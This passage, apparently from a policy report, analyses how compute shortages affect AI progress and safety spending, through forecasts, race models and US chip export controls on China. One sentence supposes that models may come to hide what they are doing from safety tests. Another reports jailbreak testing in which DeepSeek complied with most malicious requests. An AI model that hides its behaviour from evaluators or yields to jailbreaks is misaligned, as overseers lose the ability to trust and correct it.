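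Another possible explanation for the pattern is that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. In a long shortage, developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on fewer chips. The experience of Chinese developers under export controls offers some evidence on whether that search would succeed.

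### Forecasts with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast of how a compute slowdown would affect capability progress. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model has a 50 percent time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

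In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Research compute and time horizons both grew exponentially over the period, which requires a constant relationship between them. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

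Whitfill and colleagues then applied this rule to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays close to the historical trend until about 2028 and then slows. In the resulting forecast, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after spending growth slows.

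This rule is plausible but far from proven. Developers' staff also grew quickly in those years, so we can't tell from the history alone that compute caused the improvement. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but used different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some levelling off among the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but the comparison doesn't test whether experiments lead to better algorithms. The forecast also assumes that AI researchers will never be able to speed up progress without more compute.

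Other forecasts disagree mainly about that assumption and about when compute growth will slow:

- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In the example that Gan borrows from it, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts in 18 months. Gan adds the assumption that compute doubles every six months. Gundlach and colleagues object that *AI 2027*, a scenario by members of the group, and similar forecasts assume smooth gains in efficiency at any level of compute.
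- Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* takes the opposite view. It expects shortages of experimental compute and real-world data to prevent a sudden acceleration driven by software alone.
- Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, expects progress to slow from 2027. Epoch AI's work on training runs gives one reason why it might. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and they should reach the nine-month limit around 2027. If nothing replaced that third, the proportional rule would stretch a seven-month doubling to ten and a half months, though developers could respond by using more chips.
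- *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, puts the change a little later. It calculates that the computing power of a frontier training system grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, and expects slower growth after 2028.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why compute growth might slow even without a shock. Larger projects take longer to build, and investors facing uncertain returns want to see the results of one round of spending before funding the next.

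The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the world's total stock of AI computing power was growing 3.3-fold a year. If that growth fell to 2.5-fold and the leading developers' compute followed it, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about nine months under the proportional rule.

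### Why progress held up in 2026

Frontier models kept improving in 2026 at close to their earlier rate despite the shortage. Chips were scarce relative to demand, but the supply kept rising, so this progress doesn't show that compute is unimportant. In January the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In the third quarter Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of another 2 million.

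The leading developers also increased their spending faster than the world's supply was growing. Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Higher prices absorbed some of that money, but even if everything Anthropic bought had become 50 percent more expensive, four times the spending would still have paid for about 2.7 times the compute. Most of Anthropic's extra spending went to training, research and internal use rather than to serving customers.

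Some of the shortage's effect may not have shown up yet. Anthropic orders most of its capacity far ahead, so it probably contracted for many of the chips used for its 2026 models before memory ran short. Experiments that researchers couldn't run in 2026 would mainly affect 2027 models.

A moderate shortage would also be hard to see in the results. Suppose a developer planned to quadruple its research compute over the year but could only triple it. With an exponent of 0.5, its research would be running at 87 percent of the planned pace by December and would be less than two months behind. Delays with other causes, like the one Anthropic accepted for security, can be about as long.

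## Does more expensive compute make developers spend more or less on safety?

When compute becomes more expensive, developers will probably buy less of it for safety research, but they will also build less capable systems, which may be easier to make safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model of competing developers in which expensive compute lowers the risk of disaster if the difficulty of making systems safe rises fast enough with their capability. Nobody has measured how fast it rises for frontier models, so we don't know whether more expensive compute would raise or lower the risk.

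### The compute-price model

In the model, several developers race to build an advanced AI system. Each buys compute at a price of r per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Xp is the compute it uses for performance, and Xs is the compute it uses for safety. Two formulas turn these amounts into results:

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is performance, or how capable the system is.
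- s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 3 mean three chances of safety to one of disaster, or 75 percent. In general the probability is s/(1 + s).
- B and A are productivity. A developer with twice the B gets twice the performance from the same compute, and A does the same for safety.
- β and α are elasticities. One percent more compute for performance raises performance by about β percent, and one percent more compute for safety raises the safety odds by about α percent.
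- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. One percent more performance lowers the safety odds by about θ percent, unless the developer also does more safety work. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

A high θ means a large safety tax, because a developer has to give up a lot of performance to get a safe system.

The developers then compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance, so a developer with twice its only rival's performance wins two times out of three. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses an amount d. A developer's expected payoff is

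σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

where σ is the chance that no disaster happens. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, so σ is the product of their separate chances of being safe. Two developers that are each 75 percent safe give a σ of 56 percent. In another version only the winner can cause one.

More performance improves a developer's chance of winning but, if θ is above zero, makes a disaster more likely. Each developer pays the whole cost of its own safety work, while its rivals share the benefit of a lower risk, so each does less safety work than it would if they all decided together.

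### When expensive compute makes AI safer

Putting the first formula into the second gives the safety odds in terms of compute alone:

s = (A/B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ)

Suppose a developer multiplies both uses of compute by the same number c. The safety odds then change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it, so c is below 1. A number below 1 raised to a negative power is greater than 1, so the odds improve if α − θβ is negative. With identical developers, then, a higher compute price raises the chance of a safe outcome exactly when

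θ > α/β

The introduction to the paper words this condition the other way round, but the abstract and the equations support the version given here.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that four times the compute gives twice the performance. A developer starts with safety odds of 3, or a 75 percent chance of being safe, and a price rise makes it halve the compute it puts into each use. If θ is 0.5, its odds fall to 2.52, or about 72 percent. If θ is 2, they rise to 4.24, or about 81 percent. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel and the chance stays at 75 percent.

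This example covers one developer and assumes it keeps dividing its compute in the same proportions, whereas in the full model developers also choose a new split. The table below applies the model's equations to two identical developers that each start with safety odds of 9, or a 90 percent chance of being safe. It again sets α and β at 0.5 and assumes each developer loses an amount equal to half the value of the prize if there is a disaster. The price of compute then doubles, and the developers settle where neither can gain by changing its own choice.

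| After the price of compute doubles | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that neither causes a disaster | falls from 81% to 79% | rises from 81% to 82% |
| Compute bought for safety | falls by 46% | falls by 53% |
| Money spent on safety compute | rises by 8% | falls by 5% |
| Safety's share of compute | rises from 33% to 36% | falls from 67% to 60% |

Developers buy about half as much safety compute in both columns. When θ is 0.5, they spend more money on safety and give it a larger share, but the danger still grows. When θ is 2, all three fall. Extra safety work is worth most to a developer when the risk is high, so it moves compute towards safety as the risk rises and away as it falls. This is also why the chance of disaster changes so little. The exact numbers depend on invented values, but they show that we can't tell from a developer's safety budget alone whether a shortage has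 made its systems more or less dangerous.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the whole model algebraically, so they computed the outcome for many sets of values and accepted a claim if it held every time. The algebra above also supports the condition on θ. The claims about subsidies rely more on the computed results and could fail for values they didn't try.

### When the price changes for one developer

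Shortages rarely raise every developer's costs by the same amount. In the model, a lower compute price for one developer works as a subsidy, and the effect on safety depends on the size of the subsidy.

As a subsidy makes compute cheaper for one developer, the chance of a safe outcome can fall before it rises towards 100 percent. With a small subsidy, rivals can still compete. The subsidised developer buys more compute for both performance and safety, which lowers overall safety if θ is high enough, and rivals that have fallen slightly behind may neglect safety to catch up. With a very large subsidy, rivals can hardly compete, so the developer can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety.

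The benefit of a large subsidy depends on the prize having a fixed size. If better performance made the prize bigger, a dominant developer would have a reason to keep improving its system even with no rival close behind. A prize that grows with performance seems more realistic, since a more capable model can attract more customers.

Earlier race models also linked safety to the size of the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an influential 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each developer has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The developer with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e, called enmity, measures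 how much a developer minds losing to a rival.

Suppose both developers know that one leads by 0.2 and that e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. That would give the follower nearly a 40 percent chance of the full prize, which is better than the 60 percent chance of half the prize it would have if the leader won. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win and would gain nothing by doing so. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake it is its lead divided by e, so a lead of 0.4 would let it choose 0.8.

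A small lead never does harm in this model, because capability does not make safety harder. But a shortage can do harm. If it halved both developers' capability and safety still slowed them as much as before, the lead would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1 and the winner's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

Jensen and colleagues also asked who should get a moderate subsidy when the developers differ. In their examples, one developer is twice as productive at creating performance, and whoever gets the subsidy pays half the price its rival pays. If θ is very high, subsidising neither is safest. If θ is moderately high, subsidising the more productive developer is best, because a bigger lead eases the pressure on it to race. If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one is better, because widening the gap would make that developer skimp on safety. If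 only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is better unless θ is below −1.

In the model, subsidising the developer that cares more about safety is only sometimes the safer choice. A developer may be more concerned because it believes safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the concerned developer is better. But if the two disagree only moderately, the same subsidy can do more good when it goes to the rival.

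A developer may also be more concerned about safety because it expects a disaster to harm it more. Here too it is often better to subsidise the less concerned developer. If the concerned developer gets the subsidised compute, its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the concerned developer's extra safety work may not make up for that. If the less concerned developer gets it, it is under a little less pressure to compete, and the concerned developer won't sacrifice much safety to keep up.

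Real-world price differences are probably too small for the simple result about large subsidies to apply. Even the premium that small renters paid SpaceX in 2026 was well below the twofold difference in these examples. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks offering discounts only to developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

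### How a shortage changes the number of developers

The model keeps the number of developers fixed, but in reality cheap compute may attract new developers and expensive compute may force weaker ones out.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the number of developers might matter. He uses the 18-month scenario in which AI overtakes top human experts, and lets each developer choose how much of its own compute to use for capability research. With three developers, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. With two, it lasts almost 28 months and the chance is 53 percent, while with four it lasts less than 15 months and the chance is 81 percent. Gan doesn't present these figures as estimates of the real risk.

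Developers race harder when there are more of them, for two reasons. Each considers only the part of the danger that affects its own payoff, and that part is smaller when there are more developers. Each also has more rivals from which it could take the prize. A shortage that forced out one of three developers might therefore make the other two slow down. But if they bought the compute it had been using, they could also go faster, and Gan's comparison leaves this out.

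*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to a direct answer about shortages. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster once it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number.

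When few firms compete, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers can pay for more safety work as well as more speed, according to an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A shortage would then increase the risk. When many firms compete, extra resources make AGI less safe, so a shortage would reduce the risk. Firms in this crowded race continue even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average, because a disaster caused by a rival would hit them anyway, so they may as well try to win.

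Under this model, a severe shortage could both lower and raise the risk. It would leave fewer firms in the race, which makes AGI safer, but each remaining firm would have less to spend. If few firms were left, their lack of resources would add to the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A shortage might reduce the number of competitors, but it would also take resources away from the remaining firms.

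Competition can lead firms to deploy AI sooner or later. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can cause firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### Races that last for years

Jensen and colleagues assume that all developers choose once, at the same time, but real developers can watch one another, change speed and learn about safety as they go. Accounting for this mostly makes a shortage look better for safety, but only if the shortage slows capability progress.

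Whether developers can respond to one another affects how well the fear of a shared disaster restrains them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which this fear has no effect. A developer that holds back suffers the same loss if its rival causes the disaster, so the loss cancels out of its decision and it races however large the loss is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that mutual restraint is possible if firms can see one another stop. Once further development is risky enough in its model, a firm prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too. If firms can see each other's decisions immediately, each knows that its rival will notice and copy its decision to stop. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

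In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again. Two firms each choose a speed between zero and a maximum, while safety advances at a steady rate that they don't control. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. After that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and it may become more likely as the gap grows. If the danger is low, the firms can't keep to the pace of safety, because either would gain by racing ahead. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping to the pace of safety are both stable. If the danger is high enough, keeping to the pace of safety is still stable, but permanent racing isn't.

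Development has no direct cost in this model, so the price of compute has no direct effect. But a shortage could reduce the firms' maximum speed. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 if it races alone and 1 if both firms race, and the rate of disaster is constant once capability passes safety. A safe pace is then possible only if the disaster rate is at least 0.5. If a shortage lowered the maximum speed by a quarter and safety kept advancing as before, a rate of 0.25 would be enough. If safety also slowed by a quarter, the rate would have to be at least 0.375. The required rate falls because a firm gains less by breaking away when its maximum speed is lower. The shortage makes restraint possible in these cases, but the firms could still race.

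Developers might avoid the slowdown by taking compute from their customers. In Gan's paper on prizes, half of compute normally goes to capability research and safety's share is fixed. His equations imply that if every developer lost half its compute, each would raise that research share to the maximum of 95 percent and have almost as much research compute as before. The shortage would delay the end of the period by only about a week and a half.

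That is surely too extreme, because the developers' payoff leaves out customer revenue, which real developers need to pay for chips. But they seem willing to let customers bear part of a shortage, as Anthropic did when it limited use of its models.

Developers in the model also race faster when safety improves. If a rule raised every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they would increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which would offset part of the rule's benefit. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 54 percent.

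If a chip shortage does slow capability progress, safety researchers have more time before systems reach each new level of danger. Gan assumes that half of the baseline progress in safety needs no dedicated compute, so that part would continue even if chips were very scarce. But if researchers learned nothing useful in the extra time, slower development would only mean more months with dangerous systems already in use.

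### Safety that customers pay for

The compute-price model treats safety as one quantity with one value of θ. In practice, θ probably differs between kinds of harm, because customers reward some kinds of safety and not others.

Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a low or even negative θ. Few people would buy a powerful car that often crashed, so a developer can't compete on performance without safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly finds that safety spending in frontier AI is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that competition should encourage a lot of safety work on many types of accident. But it argues that developers neglect research on unlikely catastrophes.

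A rise in the price of compute could therefore have opposite effects on two kinds of safety. If θ is low for everyday reliability and high for catastrophes, the rise would make products less reliable but a catastrophe less likely. Complaints and product tests would then suggest that safety was getting worse, although the greatest danger was falling.

Some safety measures also take mainly time rather than compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that delays a model for more testing and risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. The price of compute affects the decision to delay only indirectly, depending on how much a shortage also slows those rivals.

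### What would settle the answer

Checking whether θ > α/β requires values for θ, α and β, and there is little evidence for any of them in the form the model uses. Performance on many standard tests rises with compute roughly as the formula for p describes. Some safety tests show a similar pattern, but far fewer studies have examined them. The values of 0.5 in the examples are convenient assumptions.

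The answer depends partly on how much safety work and performance each rely on compute. If safety work depends mostly on people, α is low and a compute shortage does it little harm, so the condition is easier to meet. If researchers can make up for missing chips with better algorithms, β is low too and a shortage does little to hold back performance, so the condition is harder to meet. The disagreement over whether researchers can replace compute therefore matters for safety as well as for the speed of progress.

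Researchers could find the direction of the effect without measuring α, θ and β separately. They would train a series of models with the same methods, increasing the compute for performance and for safety by the same factor each time. If the odds of safe behaviour rose with scale, α would be greater than θβ and a compute shortage would make systems less safe, whereas if the odds fell, a shortage would make them safer. For example, if using ten times as much compute for both doubled the odds of passing a safety test, α − θβ would be about 0.3.

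The closest evidence so far is a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which Jensen and colleagues cite as a possible sign that cheaper compute could improve safety. Bai and colleagues found that training models to be helpful and training them to be harmless gave similar improvements as the models got larger. But they varied the size of the models rather than the amount of compute used for safety, and their models were far less capable than today's.

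Comparing successive commercial models wouldn't work, because developers change their methods, data and staff at the same time. A controlled experiment would avoid that problem, but it could only count fairly common failures, such as harmful answers or disobeyed instructions. The most important condition is the one for disasters, which researchers can't cause just to count them. The answer may also change as models improve. Safety could keep up with capability for several generations, then fall behind once models can hide what they are doing. The same price rise would then do harm early on and help later.

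## What did restricting chip sales to China do?

US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips or chipmaking tools, have left Chinese AI developers with much less compute than their American rivals. The best Chinese models have still stayed within about seven or eight months of the best American ones. Chinese developers kept more of their chip supply than the US intended, partly by renting chips abroad. The companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so nobody outside them knows whether the shortage changed it.

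The memory shortage raised costs for developers everywhere, while the chip controls restricted only Chinese developers. In theory, a shock that restricts only one side can make either side more or less careful about safety.

### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets the rules. Nvidia responded to the early rules by designing chips that fell just below the limits. Its A800, for example, was an A100 whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* and, for the period after September 2025, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

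| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100 and H100 | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, which suits inference better than training |
| 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chipmakers lose access to a part they need |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 | Washington reverses the decision three months later |
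| August 2025 | Approves the H20 in return for 15% of the proceeds | Beijing raises security concerns about the chip |
| January 2026 | Considers H200 sales case by case | First deliveries in August |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China |

Permission to sell the H200 to China led to very few deliveries at first. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip there in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The January rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold for use in the United States and required independent testing of the chips. Nvidia had sold none by 24 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia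 H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported more licensed buyers but negligible deliveries. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, but each had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 outside mainland China.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wanted companies to rely less on American technology and would not approve large imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By then, China's import policy was restricting its supply of H200s more than US law was.

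The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be only $4,000 per chip if it covered the whole stockpile. Sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight of the chips. Most of the stockpile therefore can't have been part of that quarter's sales, and earlier deliveries were tiny. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the chips as sold, it may have recorded them under customers elsewhere, or the count may be too high.

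On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. Trump has suggested the US could allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### Where Chinese developers found compute

Some chips reached China before the controls took effect. BIS takes time to write new controls and sometimes issues licences that let sales continue for a while, so Chinese companies can stockpile chips. A condition China's competition regulator set in 2020 also requires Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs.

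Domestic chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series, have been a weaker substitute in training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after persistent technical problems. But training without Nvidia seems possible. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips.

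A Chinese company that couldn't buy the most advanced chips could apparently still rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But BIS now says a 2023 rule already barred such rentals, according to a skeptical article in National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

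The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". His comment suggests rented capacity mattered a great deal, though he had a reason to argue against the rule.

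Smuggling has been substantial too. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, describes two US prosecutions. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping restricted GPUs through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom an indictment accuses of sending more than $300 million of servers to China along similar routes. In both cases, investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records long after the chips had been shipped. The paper also cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs were smuggled in the three months to July 2025.

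The best technical evidence that restricted chips reached Chinese developers is in their models' parameters. These start as random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of that pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, searched for these traces in models whose parameters are public. Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

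Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. This assumes the same chips created the starting numbers and did the training. The fingerprint can't prove that or show where the chips were, so the developers may have rented them legally. If the estimates are right, even the smallest run would probably need a licence under the new rule, because a Blackwell chip has more than twice the rated power of an H100. The fingerprints in the newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and several others still matched Hopper chips.

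These routes reduced the shortage but didn't end it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total compute at about ten times China's. It also cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it allowed large sales of advanced chips.

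### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more efficient?

DeepSeek's V3 model made many people think the controls had backfired. According to its technical report of December 2024, the full training run took 2.79 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and salaries. Meta had used 30.8 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many, on faster H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, and V3 beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

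Part of the saving comes from a sparse design called a mixture of experts. The model contains many small networks, the experts, and a router picks a few for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so each token takes about an eighteenth of the compute it would in a conventional model of the same total size.

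That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because a conventional model of that size would probably be better. DeepSeek's report on V2, the previous version, has a more useful comparison. V2 needed 172,800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, 42.5 percent fewer than the 300,600 needed by the company's older conventional model with 67 billion parameters. V2 used more than two thirds fewer parameters per token, but GPU-hours fell by a smaller proportion, partly because experts sit on different chips, which have to exchange data.

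Another method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model is in use. To write each token, a language model reads stored numbers for every earlier token. With 128 attention heads, each storing two lists of 128 numbers, a standard design would keep 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek stores a compressed version with 576 numbers, a 57-fold reduction, and reconstructs what it needs from that.

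DeepSeek's older model already saved some of this memory in a simpler way, so the improvement over that model was smaller. V2 cut the memory by 93.3 percent, partly by also storing each number in fewer bits, and could generate up to 5.76 times as many tokens per second. This makes a model much cheaper to serve but does little to reduce training costs.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit. This halves the memory they take up and can double the speed of the calculations that use them. Rounding errors can build up at lower precision, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks and kept sensitive steps at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of its value with 16-bit training. The total saving was less than half because some of the work still used higher precision.

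The controls can't have prompted the basic ideas behind two of these methods. Researchers at Google published a large mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and Nvidia, Arm and Intel described 8-bit formats for training in September 2022, a month before the first controls. Latent attention came later, in 2024, but Google researchers had proposed a simpler way to shrink the same memory in 2019. Every developer with customers also has a reason to want cheaper inference, even when chips are plentiful.

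Some of DeepSeek's engineering looks like a direct response to the controls. The H800 was designed with slow links to other chips, so DeepSeek limited how many groups of chips each token could be sent to and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 cores to manage communication. This work recovered performance lost to the controls and would have been less useful to a developer with full-speed H100s.

The more general methods help everyone. Suppose one developer has 10 units of compute, another has 1, and a new method doubles what each unit can do, giving them the equivalent of 20 and 2. The second developer can train a better model than before, but the first still has ten times as much effective compute. If the method works better at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for some earlier advances, that ratio grows.

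Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese models are no more compute-efficient than American ones, and that researchers in both countries already try as hard as they can to save compute. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, made a similar argument in January 2025. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3 matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost one would expect from the usual decline in training costs. Outsiders can't check the claim properly because most American developers don't publish their training compute. The comparison with Llama supports the view that Chinese models are more efficient, but Meta had deliberately chosen a conventional design for that model.

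The chip shortage probably led DeepSeek to adopt known methods sooner and combine them with unusual care. There is little sign that this made up for the missing chips, and DeepSeek seems to have moved to Blackwell chips when it could.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind. Both estimates predate Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, and may be out of date.

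The lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the world's total stock, a tenfold difference equals about 23 months of growth. National totals probably exaggerate the disadvantage of any one Chinese developer, since much of America's compute serves customers or belongs to companies that don't train frontier models. Chinese developers can also copy published methods and train on the outputs of American models. And a Chinese model can score close to American ones on standard tests while remaining weaker at work the tests don't cover.

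The gap between open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones is a different measure from China's lag behind the United States. The two are easy to confuse because the best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones closed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind closed ones on average, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a gap of about four to eight months that December. If OpenAI released its best model's parameters, the open-closed gap would almost vanish, but China would be as far behind as before. Epoch AI's figure also covers a period when Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models.

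### Safety work with fewer chips

Chinese developers have published less about safety than the leading American ones, though more than they used to. Zhipu signed the international safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set that December. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework for managing severe risks. The laboratory also tested models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and deception. DeepSeek added safety tests when it published its paper on the R1 reasoning model in *Nature* that September.

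Outside testing found that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but the difference is too large to be explained by small choices in the test.

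A shortage of chips might have contributed, because some safety costs are no lower for smaller developers. Astral Codex Ten guesses that a large company would spend $25 million on tests for catastrophic risks. That is trivial for a company that spends billions on training, but more than four times the cost of V3's training run. But training a model to refuse malicious requests usually takes a small part of the compute needed to build it. The whole final stage of V3's training took about 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2 percent of the total, so DeepSeek could have extended it considerably without much delay.

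Two Chinese AI executives have said that a shortage of compute holds back their models' capabilities, but neither said that safety work had suffered. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips rather than money. Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

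There are no spending data to settle the question. Epoch AI's breakdown of the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) doesn't list safety separately. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish even less. Frameworks and test results show only what a company discloses, and a company could do a lot of safety work without publishing any.

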